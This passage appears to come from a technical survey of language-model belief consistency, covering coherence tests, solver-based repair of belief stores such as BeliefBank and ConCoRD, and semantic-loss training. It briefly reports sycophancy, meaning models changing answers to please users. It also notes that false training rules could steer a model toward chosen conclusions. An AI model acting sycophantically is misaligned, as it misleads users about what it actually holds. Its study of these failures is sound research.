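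Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested these rules on 15 models' forecasts of share prices. In each of 100 cases, they showed a model 60 days of a share's returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range. They asked about 14 overlapping ranges, each in a separate conversation. In one especially bad set of answers, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a range just below zero, 0.3833 to a range just above it, and 0.8167 to the two combined. The last figure should have been 0.7833.

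A gambler could guarantee a profit at these odds by buying bets on the two separate ranges and selling a bet on the combined one, a set of bets known as a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the largest profit a gambler could guarantee per unit staked, which here is about 0.011. This is also the smallest correction that would make the probabilities consistent. If the two lower probabilities rise by 0.011 and the highest falls by 0.011, the two lower ones add up to the highest.

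The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6 fell between the two, so the newest models in the test were not the most coherent. More coherent models tended to make more accurate forecasts.

Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questions for GPT-OSS-120B alone. Adding an irrelevant remark, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", usually made its answers less coherent, and the worst remarks increased the incoherence about tenfold. The incoherence almost disappeared when the researchers asked about all 14 ranges in one question instead of one at a time. Consistency is therefore harder to achieve for a belief store that queries statements separately.

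The measured consistency of a model's stated beliefs also depends on how researchers read a probability from it. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, gave models texts to which exactly one of three labels applied, and asked whether a given label was right and whether it was not. The table shows how far the two probabilities' sum was from 1, and how often the model gave the same answer to both questions.

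| Model and method (September 2026) | Average distance from 1 | "No" to both (of 480 pairs) | "Yes" to both (of 480 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, probability of the next token | 0.293 | 196 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, probability it states | 0.122 | 10 | 47 |
| Jev 1.13, a model built to return probabilities | 0.064 | 1 | 31 |

The same Qwen model rejected both statements in 41 per cent of pairs when measured by one method and in 2 per cent when measured by the other. This difference matters for belief stores because many take a belief's strength from next-token probabilities. Li and colleagues turned off Qwen's reasoning, which may have made its answers less coherent.

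When the researchers asked Jev about the three labels separately, its probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. They should have added up to 1, because exactly one label had to be right.

GPT-5 did much better on a similar test. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, asked it how likely Joe Biden and Donald Trump were to win various states in the 2020 election, and compared its answers with those that 553 Americans had given shortly before the vote. GPT-5's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to 1 almost perfectly, while people's often didn't. But it still sometimes rated two events happening together as more likely than one of them alone, which can't be true. The researchers tested GPT-5 in November 2025, five years after the election, and knowing the results may have made it easier to give consistent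 probabilities.

### Stability across contexts and conversations

A model that gives the same answer in every fresh conversation can still change it when other text surrounds the question. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) tested this by placing an irrelevant sentence on the same topic before each question. For example, before the question of which EP a singer released in 2019, it added that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. The study collected 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, and measured how much the answers shifted.

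Wu and colleagues' six sets of questions include CommonsenseQA, which makes this one of the few recent tests to cover everyday knowledge. On that set, a randomly chosen right answer was more stable than a randomly chosen wrong one about 72 per cent of the time, averaged over 16 models. Repeating the question without the extra sentences separated right answers from wrong ones less well, at 64 per cent, and asking the model how confident it was barely beat chance, at 54 per cent. Stability is useful evidence that an answer is right, but many stable answers are wrong. Newer models also tended to be more stable on a set of statistics questions.

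Misleading text has a much larger effect. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found 995 factual questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, its accuracy on these questions fell to 33.8 per cent. In one example, other speakers in the conversation agreed on the wrong name for a past vice-president of the International Mathematical Union.

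This isn't inconsistency in the same sense. Someone who hears several people agree on a different answer has some reason to reconsider, so the ideal amount of change is not zero. The more interesting result is about which answers survived. The researchers asked about eight or so neighbouring facts for each question and combined the results into one score:

neighbour score = (share of right answers to the main question) × (geometric mean of the shares for its neighbours)

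If a model always gets the main question right, and gets its three neighbours right 90, 90 and 10 per cent of the time, the score is about 0.43. Among questions that Qwen3-30B had always answered correctly, interference by a single speaker lowered accuracy by 17.6 points for the 35 per cent with the highest scores and by 28.8 points for the 35 per cent with the lowest. Xu and colleagues conclude that a belief is more robust when the model also gets the surrounding facts right. They tested open models with about 30 billion parameters on facts about subjects such as science, sport and the arts.

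Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measured how well a belief holds up alongside the model's own other beliefs. Suppose a model accepts that Oslo is in Norway but has not ruled out that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Norway is then less secure than it looks. The researchers define the stability of a belief P as

stability = (number of statements x for which P stays above the belief threshold, given x) ÷ (number of statements x)

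where x runs through all the other statements that the model does not reject. They took the probabilities from the model's activations with a probe, so the measure concerns what the probe detects and not what the model says.

Across 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the typical stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the meanings of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. Word meanings are the closest of these to everyday knowledge. Dies and colleagues then challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. Among beliefs that the models held equally strongly, the less stable ones moved more in 83.3 per cent of model and subject combinations. So the strength that a belief store records for a belief doesn't fully indicate how easily the model will give it up.

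In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a guessing game to test how consistent a model's choice is when the model has nothing written down to rely on. They told the model to secretly choose one of ten numbers or things, then answer another model's yes-or-no questions about it. After each answer, they copied the conversation and asked in the copy which item the model had chosen, so they could track the choice without affecting the game.

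All four models tested (GPT-4o, DeepSeek v3.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Seed-1.6, all from 2024 or 2025) changed their choice at least once in nearly every game. GPT-4o switched in 43 per cent of turns when choosing a number and 23 per cent when choosing a thing, but it never openly contradicted itself. A model can switch from polar bear to panda without contradicting itself if its earlier answers are true of both. DeepSeek v3.1 did contradict itself openly, in 81 per cent of the number games, or 29 per cent with reasoning turned on.

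Luo and colleagues treat these changes as a lack of stable internal beliefs. A simpler explanation is that the model never made a choice and picked something that fitted the conversation whenever they asked. Either way, a secret choice is a poor guide to commonsense beliefs. A model learns in training that birds have no gills, and that knowledge stays in its weights across conversations. But it may lose a choice made during a game unless that choice is in the text.

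### What distorts the figures

A supposed rewording may change the meaning slightly. One of Gu and Chen's rephrased questions is "Is the ground made wet?", which isn't quite the same as "Is the ground wet?" Li, He and Li found a related problem in their test of labels when they described the same event as "not X" and as "either Y or Z". Jev's probabilities for the two descriptions differed by 0.060 on average. That is almost as large as its 0.064 error on negation, so some of the apparent failure to handle "not" may be sensitivity to wording.

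Forcing a model to answer yes or no can distort the results in either direction. If the model has no opinion, two forced guesses may conflict even though it holds no conflicting beliefs. A bias towards "yes" can inflate scores. Some of the smaller OPT models that Sahu and colleagues tested would have outscored larger ones if the test had contained no false statements. Dies and colleagues avoid forced guesses by giving their probe a third label, "neither", for statements on which the model seems to have no view.

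Random sampling makes models look less consistent, because the same question can get different answers by chance. Li, He and Li estimated this effect by sending every question to Jev twice. Chance variation could account for an average error of about 0.013, roughly a fifth of the error they measured. In the share-price test, GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers to 95 per cent of the questions across five attempts, so averaging its answers removed little of the incoherence.

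A model can be consistent and wrong. A model that always gave each of Li, He and Li's labels a probability of one third, and its negation two thirds, would pass all their tests without reading the texts. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports examples from AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. On the hardest tasks, agents behaved consistently across attempts in 61 cases, and the scoring program marked 52 of these wrong. About 30 per cent of those 52 were right but worded differently from the expected answer, so roughly 36 of the 61 were wrong.

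## Repairing a belief store with hand-written rules

A consistency score shows that some of a model's answers conflict, but not which ones to change. BeliefBank (Kassner et al., 2021) was an early attempt to make those changes automatically. It keeps a frozen model's answers in a belief store, checks them against rules that people have selected, and relabels the answers that conflict most with the rest. It can also add the model's earlier answers to the prompt when it asks a new question.

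### Beliefs and rules

Each belief in the store is a sentence with a true-or-false label and a strength. Each rule, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail", has a weight, which is the penalty for breaking it. X can stand for anything, so one rule covers every animal in the store. BeliefBank uses three kinds of rule.

- Implications lead from a category to a property or a wider category, as in the rule about dogs and tails. The researchers picked these from ConceptNet's entries on 121 common concepts and removed the false ones by hand. They avoided ambiguous words such as "bat".
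- Exclusions state that nothing belongs to both of two categories, such as birds and fish. They come from the category trees in ConceptNet and WordNet (a database of English words), on the assumption that neighbouring categories don't overlap. Each exclusion takes two rules, one in each direction.
- Backward rules lead from a property to the things that have it. "If X has a tail, X is a dog or a cat or ..." continues through every animal with a tail in the collection.

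Without the backward rules, a program could always settle a conflict easily by rejecting the condition of a rule. A backward rule makes this harder. If the program rejects "X is a dog" but keeps "X has a tail", X has to be something else on the rule's list. The collection contains 1,836 implications and 388 exclusions, which makes 2,612 rules when each exclusion counts as two.

### Finding the cheapest repair

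A repair program has two competing aims. It should leave few rules broken, but it should also change few of the model's answers. Kassner and colleagues combine the two by treating each answer as one more rule, which the program can break for a price. The price depends on how confident the model was:

total cost = λ × (confidences of the beliefs it relabels) + (weights of the rules that stay broken)

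The constant λ (lambda) sets how much the model's confidence counts relative to the rules. Finding the labels with the lowest total penalty is a weighted MaxSAT (maximum satisfiability) problem. The program first rewrites each rule as a list of alternatives, at least one of which must be true. For example, "If X is a bird, X is not a fish" becomes "X is not a bird, or X is not a fish".

Suppose a model believes that a swallow is a bird (0.9), that it is a fish (0.6) and that it has gills (0.5). There are four rules: birds are not fish (1.0), fish are not birds (1.0), fish have gills (0.8) and birds have no gills (0.8). The table gives the penalty for every possible set of labels when λ is 1.

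| Bird? | Fish? | Gills? | Cost of relabelled beliefs | Cost of broken rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.5 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Yes | No | No | 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| No | Yes | No | 1.4 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| No | No | Yes | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| No | No | No | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

The first row shows the model's own answers, which break three of the four rules. The repair with the lowest penalty, 0.9, makes the swallow a fish with gills. The correct repair has a penalty of 1.1 because it drops two beliefs instead of one. The model was most confident in the true belief, but the two false beliefs are consistent with each other and together have more weight. Both repairs satisfy every rule that applies, so both score 100 per cent for consistency, and that score alone can't distinguish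 the true one.

Further beliefs can favor the correct repair. Suppose the model also believes that a swallow has wings (0.9), and there is a weak backward rule that whatever has wings is a bird (0.5). Calling the swallow a fish now breaks that rule, so the penalty for this repair is 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. Also dropping the belief that it has wings would bring the penalty to 1.8. The correct repair still has a penalty of 1.1, which is now the lowest.

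The result also depends on λ. If λ is 2, the correct repair has a penalty of 2.2, but a bird with gills has a penalty of 2 × 0.6 + 0.8 = 2.0, so the solver leaves one rule broken. If λ is 4, changing nothing has the lowest penalty.

Kassner and colleagues tuned λ and the rule weights on 1,072 labelled facts about seven animals and plants, which they kept out of the test. They used two rule weights, one for implications and exclusions and the other for backward rules. A rule with many exceptions therefore counted as much as a rule of the same kind with none.

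The swallow example has only eight possible sets of labels, but the number doubles with each new sentence. BeliefBank's test has about 147 sentences for each animal or plant, which allows more than 10⁴⁴ combinations. No known method solves every MaxSAT problem quickly, but modern solvers handle many practical ones well without trying every combination. BeliefBank uses the Z3 solver.

### Reminding the model of what it said

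The solver corrects answers after the model has given them. BeliefBank's other method, feedback, tries to improve the model's initial answer by placing three stored beliefs before the question. For example, the model wrongly answered "yes" when asked whether a swallow has gills, but answered "no" when reminded of its own earlier statement that a swallow is not a fish.

The system uses the rules to choose the reminders. Before asking whether a poodle is an animal, it works out which stored beliefs would conflict with a "yes" and which with a "no". A "no" would conflict with the beliefs that a poodle is a dog and that it is a mammal, so both are good candidates for reminders. The system picks the three beliefs with the strongest potential conflicts, and uses random beliefs about poodles if it finds no relevant ones.

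The reminders contain only what the model has already said, so nobody knows exactly why they help. Kassner and colleagues suggest that they may direct the model's attention to the important facts or clarify which sense of a word is meant. For example, "A swallow has wings" makes it clear that the question is about the bird.

### The experiment with animals and plants

The test covered 85 animals and plants and 12,525 facts, each a short sentence with a true-or-false label. The model was the T5-large version of Macaw, with 770 million parameters, and it stayed frozen throughout. The questions arrived in ten equal batches, and in set-ups with a solver, it ran again on the whole store after each batch.

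Far more of the sentences were false than true, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored well on plain accuracy. The researchers therefore used F1, which combines precision (the share of sentences labelled true that are true) and recall (the share of true sentences labelled true):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macaw's recall was about 98 per cent, but its precision was only about 54 per cent. It accepted nearly all the true sentences but also many false ones, including "A poodle is a bathroom".

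| Set-up | F1 after the first batch | F1 after five batches | F1 after all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 69.2 | 69.3 | 69.3 |
| Random reminders about the same subject | 69.2 | 77.0 | 77.8 |
| Relevant reminders | 69.2 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| Solver | 72.3 | 80.1 | 85.8 |
| Relevant reminders and solver | 72.4 | 83.6 | 86.6 |

The next table gives the consistency score of the whole store after each batch, in per cent.

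| Batch | Model alone | Random reminders | Relevant reminders | Solver | Relevant reminders and solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.2 | 73.2 | 73.2 | 98.2 | 98.8 |
| 2 | 73.7 | 72.9 | 77.8 | 97.1 | 98.2 |
| 3 | 74.0 | 73.6 | 79.3 | 96.5 | 97.6 |
| 4 | 72.8 | 73.3 | 80.1 | 96.2 | 97.8 |
| 5 | 72.4 | 73.5 | 80.6 | 96.3 | 97.9 |
| 6 | 72.3 | 72.6 | 79.7 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
| 7 | 72.3 | 72.5 | 80.1 | 96.1 | 97.3 |
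| 8 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 80.5 | 96.1 | 97.2 |
| 9 | 72.4 | 72.5 | 80.8 | 96.0 | 97.1 |
| 10 | 72.5 | 72.3 | 81.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 |

The solver alone raised F1 by 16.5 points. Adding reminders raised it by only 0.8 more by the end, although they had helped more in the earlier batches.

Consistency improved sooner than accuracy. After one batch, the solver had made the store 98.2 per cent consistent, but F1 was only 3.1 points above the model's own score. Over the next nine batches, consistency fell slightly while F1 rose by 13.5 points. This fits the swallow example, in which the solver could satisfy all the rules straight away but needed the extra belief about wings to reach the right answer.

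Random reminders raised F1 by 8.5 points without changing consistency. Relevant reminders improved both, presumably because the system selects them for their potential to conflict with the new answer.

The accuracy gains are probably somewhat inflated because the rules also supplied some of the labels. People labelled only the facts that didn't follow from others, and the rest of the labels came from the rules. When the solver changes an answer to fit a rule, it also makes the answer more likely to match the label, even if the rule is wrong in that case. Kassner and colleagues call the labels "silver" instead of gold because the rules have exceptions.

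### When repairs go wrong

Macaw's beliefs included both that a pine is a plant and that it is a vertebrate. The solver correctly dropped "vertebrate", because dropping "plant" would have conflicted with other beliefs, such as that a pine is a tree.

The same reasoning that helped with the swallow can also produce a bad repair. Macaw correctly believed that a rat is not a cat, but the solver changed this to "a rat is a cat". Macaw also believed that rats catch mice and have tails. Each such belief slightly supported the idea that rats are cats, and together they outweighed a strong rule that should have kept the two categories separate. The result therefore depends on how many rules apply to a question as well as on how good they are.

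Reminders have a different weakness, which is that they can spread early mistakes. Macaw answered that a poodle is a dog when asked without reminders. But when reminded of its earlier wrong answer that a poodle is not a mammal, it answered that a poodle is not a dog. Asking the same questions in a different order could therefore leave different beliefs in the store.

Waiting until the model has answered everything doesn't solve this problem. Kassner and colleagues collected all of Macaw's unaided answers, then asked every question again with relevant reminders drawn from the full set. F1 was 74.5, compared with 79.5 when the store grew batch by batch. The likely reason is that the unaided answers contained more mistakes, whereas in the growing store each improved answer could become a reminder for later questions.

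BeliefBank's rules are also limited because each implication or exclusion links just two sentences, while a set of claims can be inconsistent even when every pair in it is compatible. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that such sets exist whenever the number of claims is a triangular number from 3 upwards (3, 6, 10 and so on). For example, suppose three switches can each be on or off, and someone claims that the first differs from the second, the second from the third, and the third from the first. Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three.

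QXR, a system from He and colleagues, uses no hand-written rules. A language model judges whether groups of claims are consistent, and QXR narrows each conflict down to a minimal group of claims, then deletes a small set of claims to resolve all the conflicts it has found. It kept substantially more valid claims than a model that judged the whole set at once. Deleting a claim is more cautious than reversing it, as BeliefBank would by changing "a swallow is a bird" to "a swallow is not a bird."

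### Parts of everyday things

Rules with two conditions can catch some conflicts that comparing beliefs in pairs would miss. For example, if a tree's leaves are above its trunk and the trunk is above the roots, then the leaves are above the roots. In *Do language models have coherent mental models of everyday things?* (2022), Gu, Dalvi Mishra and Clark used rules like this to test and repair models' beliefs about the parts of 100 familiar objects, such as eggs, trees and flashlights. They call their dataset ParRoT.

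Three crowd workers sketched how the parts of each object fit together, using relations such as "above", "surrounds" and "requires". The sketches contained 2,752 relations, and a program added others that followed from them, bringing the total to 11,720 true or false statements. The researchers asked GPT-3 and the 11-billion-parameter version of Macaw about every relation between every pair of parts. One model answered that an egg's yolk surrounds the shell and also that the shell surrounds the yolk.

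The table shows how often each model broke a rule whose condition it believed.

| Kind of rule | Example | GPT-3 (%) | Macaw (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | If A is next to B, B is next to A | 66.4 | 30.0 |
| Asymmetric | If A surrounds B, B does not surround A | 23.0 | 65.0 |
| Inverse | If A is above B, B is below A | 71.1 | 33.6 |
| Transitive | If A is above B and B is above C, A is above C | 32.2 | 10.1 |
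| All applicable rules | – | 42.8 | 19.2 |

Macaw's overall figure looks good mainly because about three quarters of the rules that applied to its answers were transitive, the kind it broke least often.

The contrast between the models arises partly because Macaw answered "true" for 57.8 per cent of the statements and GPT-3 for only 12.6 per cent. Random answers at those rates would break the asymmetric rules about 58 and 13 per cent of the time. Both models broke them more often than that, with GPT-3 doing so 23.0 per cent of the time. Both broke the symmetric rules less often than random answers would. The comparison is rough, because the share of "true" answers varies between relations, but it suggests that the models often gave the same answer when the parts of a statement were swapped.

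Gu and colleagues then applied a MaxSAT solver with all four kinds of rule. They made the rules hard, setting the penalty for breaking one so high that the solver never does. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 53.8 to 70.3 per cent and Macaw's from 59.5 to 79.3. Before the repair, neither model had done clearly better than the 59 per cent that answering "true" every time would have scored.

Hard rules suit this subject because they follow from what the words mean. If A is above B, then B is below A. This has no exceptions, unlike the rule that birds can fly. Because the rules are hard, the solver can't break a sound rule to satisfy many weak hints, as it did with the rat. Rules of the same kind helped produce the labels, as in BeliefBank, but that is less of a concern here. After the repair, no rule was broken, but between a fifth and a third of the labels were still wrong.

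### Training the rules into the model

BeliefBank and ParRoT both leave the model unchanged, so it will make the same mistakes whenever someone uses it without the solver. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, instead fine-tuned models to follow BeliefBank's rules by themselves.

Their method uses a "semantic loss". A loss is a number that training tries to make as small as possible, and this one is small when the model's answers are likely to satisfy a rule:

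loss = −log P(the rule holds)

For if-then rules, the method calculates this probability with the formula from Richardson and colleagues' golden retriever example, where p is now the probability that the model answers "yes". For example, if p(flower) is 0.9 and p(mortal) is 0.4, the rule "if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal" holds with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46.

Training could raise this to 0.82 by increasing p(mortal) to 0.8. It could also do so by reducing p(flower) to 0.3, which would teach the model that a daffodil is probably not a flower. As with the swallow, the rule doesn't determine which belief should change.

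Calanzone and colleagues deal with this by adding known facts. If the training data include the fact that a daffodil is a flower, the only acceptable combination of answers is "yes" to both questions, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Raising p(mortal) to 0.8 now increases this probability to 0.72, while lowering p(flower) to 0.3 reduces it to 0.12.

They first trained Macaw-large, the size that BeliefBank used, on facts about seven animals and plants, and tested it on 85 others. They left out of the training data any facts that appear only as conclusions of rules, so the model had to infer them.

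| Model | F1 | Consistency score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw, as released | 0.81 | 83 |
| Macaw with ConCoRD, a solver | 0.91 | 91 |
| Macaw, ordinary training on the same facts | 0.03 | 72 |
| Macaw, trained with the semantic loss | 0.96 | 99 |

Ordinary training failed because about 90 per cent of the facts were false, and the model learned to answer "false" to nearly everything. Ordinary training did much better when the data included some of the missing conclusions. With three quarters of all the labelled facts, it reached an F1 of 0.97 and a consistency score of 98 per cent, about the same as the semantic loss with that data. The semantic loss is therefore most useful when labelled facts are scarce.

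ConCoRD got its rules from another language model, while the trained model learned from BeliefBank's own rules and was tested against the same general rules, so the result doesn't show that training beats a solver in general. A fairer comparison would use a solver with those rules, like the one in BeliefBank. The 2021 figures can't provide that comparison, because Macaw scored differently before any repair (69.3 for F1 and 72.5 per cent for consistency), so the two tests must differ in other ways.

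Once trained, the model answered questions faster than ConCoRD. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (Calanzone, Teso and Vergari, 2024), an earlier version of the work, reports about 35 minutes for training and 40 minutes for answering all the questions. ConCoRD needed 61 minutes to answer them. Even with training included, the trained model would therefore take less total time by the second run.

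### Side effects of training

Experiments on larger models showed a drawback. Calanzone and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on different kinds of rule and measured the effect on each. In the table, "implication" is the consistency score for if-then rules, and "negation" is the share of statements for which the model gave opposite answers to the statement and its negation. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

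| Model | F1 on facts | Implication | Negation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, as released | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 52.3 |
| Llama 2 70B, as released | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 44.9 |
| 7B, ordinary training on facts | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 116.9 |
| 7B, negation rules | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 62.2 |
| 7B, implication rules | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 67.2 |
| 7B, both kinds of rule | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 62.2 |

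The model trained only on implications became almost perfect at them but lost nearly all its ability to handle "not", giving the same answer to a statement and its negation 99 per cent of the time. Training on negation alone caused the opposite problem. The model trained on both avoided these extremes and had the best average across all the consistency measures, better than a model ten times its size, but it was clearly less accurate on facts than the model trained only on implications.

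Calanzone and colleagues conclude that their method doesn't harm fluency, although training on both kinds of rule raised perplexity by about a fifth. Ordinary training raised it much more. Training on both kinds of rule also raised the newer Llama 3.1 8B's average across the measures from 0.52 to 0.78.

Training Llama 2 7B on ConceptNet rules about six broad categories, including dogs, cars and boats, also improved some of its scores on 432 narrower categories. F1 on facts rose from 0.21 to 0.72 and the implication score from 0.63 to 0.80. But the score for rules in reverse (if X lacks the property, X is not in the category) fell from 0.84 to 0.59.

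The argument for this kind of training has since become broader. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that standard training scores each answer separately and so never penalises a conflict between two answers. They propose adding a second term:

training objective = (score against correct answers or rewards) + λ × (consistency between related answers)

Without the first term, a model could become consistent trivially, for instance by giving the same answer to every question, however it is worded. Pres and colleagues see sycophancy, in which a model changes its answer to suit the user's opinion, as one form of inconsistency that such training could reduce. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made sycophancy worse in models built for studying it.

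Richardson and colleagues give a mathematical reason to doubt that rules could replace ordinary training on text. They measure how much a requirement tells a model by how few combinations of labels satisfy it:

information in bits = −log₂ (share of combinations that satisfy the requirement)

Three of the four combinations satisfy an if-then rule, so the rule carries about 0.4 bits. A ten-token sentence from the training text carries 10 bits, because the model must accept all ten tokens and only one combination in 1,024 does that. Rules are a weaker signal by this measure. Richardson and colleagues suggest that rules may be more useful for choosing training examples, but they trained no models to test this. The argument is also a weak objection to the method of Calanzone and colleagues, who add rules to a model that has already learned from text.

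### Choosing between a solver and training

| | Solver with a frozen model | Training with a semantic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Its answers and confidences | Its weights |
| When it needs the rules | Every time it repairs the store | Only during training |
| Use of labelled facts | Setting λ and the rule weights | Preventing the model from satisfying rules with false answers |
| Correcting a bad rule | Change the rule and run the solver again | Train again |
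| Effect on the model's other answers | None, unless the system feeds beliefs back | Possible, as with negation |
| Typical failure | Many weak rules outweigh a true belief | The model improves on one kind of rule and gets worse at another |

Unlike training, a solver works with a commercial model whose weights are private, provided the developer exposes the model's confidences or the system can estimate them. A solver also leaves a record, so someone who finds "a rat is a cat" in the store can trace which rules caused the change, which isn't possible with a trained model. However, a solver only keeps the sentences it has processed consistent. Calanzone and colleagues note that it can ensure consistency within one run but not between separate runs, a problem that BeliefBank reduces by reconsidering its whole store each time.

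Training covers questions that nobody has put in a store, but it does not guarantee consistent answers. It also makes bad rules more dangerous. Calanzone and colleagues warn that incorrect rules could make a model less consistent and less fluent, and that someone could use false rules to steer it towards chosen conclusions. They add that models can be sensitive to the wording of training questions, and they tried to limit this by mixing two formats.

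The two approaches can be combined, since a solver can still check the answers of a model trained in this way. Both depend on the quality of the rules, and BeliefBank's rules required manual work even for a small set of animals and plants. Kassner and colleagues suggested asking the model itself for rules, which would save that work but introduce the model's own mistakes.

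## Repairing beliefs with rules that a model supplies

BeliefBank's solver relied on rules that people had to collect and check. Three later systems get their rules from a model instead. ConCoRD (2022) uses a small classifier to detect conflicts between answers, maieutic prompting (2022) builds rules from a language model's explanations, and REFLEX (2023) has a model write premises for each answer and check whether the answer follows from them. All three leave the main model frozen and pass the beliefs and rules to a MaxSAT solver, as BeliefBank did.

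### Spotting conflicts between answers

Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, describe a version of Macaw that gives the answers that a sparrow is a bird and a bird has feet, but that a sparrow does not have feet. Their system ConCoRD uses natural language inference (NLI) to look for such conflicts. NLI is the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither.

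1. A question-answering model gives one or more possible answers to each question, with a probability for each.
2. A small T5 model rewrites each question and answer as a statement.
3. An NLI classifier compares the statements in pairs. ConCoRD turns each entailment or contradiction into a rule, and drops any rule in which the classifier has little confidence.
4. The solver chooses one answer to each question.

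It looks for the choice with the highest score:

score = (odds of every chosen answer, multiplied together) × (1 − c for every broken rule, multiplied together)

The odds of an answer with probability p are p ÷ (1 − p), and c is the classifier's confidence in the rule. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, which a MaxSAT solver can handle.

In one example, a model's top answer is Tbilisi for both the capital of Georgia and the capital of Afghanistan. Suppose it gives Tbilisi a probability of 0.8 for Georgia and 0.6 for Afghanistan, where its second answer is Kabul at 0.4 (these numbers are invented). The odds for these three answers are 4, 1.5 and 0.67, respectively. If the classifier gives a probability of 0.9 that Tbilisi can't be both capitals, keeping both answers scores 4 × 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.6. Switching Afghanistan to Kabul scores 4 × 0.67 = 2.7, so the solver switches. In practice,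 a tuned setting also controls the classifier's weight relative to the model's.

Mitchell and colleagues tested ConCoRD on BeliefBank's facts about animals and plants. They also ran the same solver with BeliefBank's own rules in place of the classifier's.

| Set-up | Macaw-large, F1 | Macaw-large, consistency (%) | Macaw-3B, F1 | Macaw-3B, consistency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.83 | 83.5 | 0.86 | 87.1 |
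| ConCoRD | 0.91 | 92.0 | 0.93 | 94.7 |
| Solver with BeliefBank's rules | 0.86 | 93.4 | 0.91 | 93.6 |

The consistency score counts violations of BeliefBank's rules in every row. Even so, the classifier's rules gave both models a better F1 and the larger one slightly better consistency. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that detecting and filtering rules case by case may work better than rigidly applying a fixed list.

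The bottom row also allows a rough comparison between using a solver and training a model. The version of Macaw-large that Calanzone and colleagues trained on BeliefBank's rules did better on both measures than the solver using the same rules, although the two tests were not identical.

ConCoRD's advantage probably comes partly from outside knowledge, because its classifier learned from sentence pairs that people had labelled. The sparrow conflict involves three statements, so a classifier that compares two at a time can catch it only by supplying the third itself, for example by judging that "a sparrow is a bird" entails "a sparrow has feet".

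ConCoRD also raised accuracy on groups of questions about the same picture, from 65.6 to 70.6 per cent for one model and from 78.4 to 80.4 for another. Choosing perfectly between each model's top two answers would have raised accuracy to 82.4 and 88.2 per cent, so ConCoRD achieved less than a third of the possible gain for each model. It adds no beliefs of its own, so it can't check a wrong answer unless someone also asks a related question.

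### Asking why a statement is true and why it is false

Maieutic prompting generates new statements to test an answer against. It takes its name from Socrates' method of questioning people to expose contradictions in their beliefs. Jung and colleagues used it with a 2022 version of GPT-3 on true-or-false questions.

One example statement is that war cannot have a tie. The system adds "True, because" and GPT-3 completes the sentence, here by saying that a war always has a victor and a loser. The system then does the same with "False, because". Prompting GPT-3 to justify both answers can produce reasons it would not have given if it had explained before answering.

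The system then applies the negation test to each explanation, which passes if GPT-3 accepts either the statement or its negation but not both. If the explanation passes, that branch of the tree ends. If it fails, the system asks GPT-3 why the explanation would be true and why it would be false. The system stops after two levels and prunes any branch whose last statement fails the test. With three explanations for each answer at the first level and one at the second, a tree contains at most 6 + 12 = 18 explanations.

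Every explanation also supplies a rule. When GPT-3 writes that Captain Kirk is not part of *Star Wars* because he is a character in *Star Trek*, the rule is that if he is a character in *Star Trek*, he is not part of *Star Wars*. One way to weight the rule uses GPT-3's own probabilities:

rule weight = p(E | Q, A) ÷ [p(E | Q, A) + p(E | Q, not A)]

Here p(E | Q, A) is the probability that GPT-3 writes explanation E for answer A to question Q. If GPT-3 is four times as likely to write the *Star Trek* sentence after "False" as after "True", the rule gets a weight of 0.8. This formula connects an explanation only to the statement it explains, so the best version of the system replaces these rules with those of an NLI classifier, which compares every pair of statements in the tree. The solver then labels the whole tree, including the original question.

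The table gives accuracy on the development sets of three tests of common sense and general facts. Self-consistency, the method in the middle row, takes a majority vote over 20 separate explanations.

| Method | Com2Sense (%) | CommonsenseQA 2.0 (%) | CREAK (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompting | 58.1 | 54.1 | 60.3 |
| Self-consistency | 61.4 | 60.8 | 70.5 |
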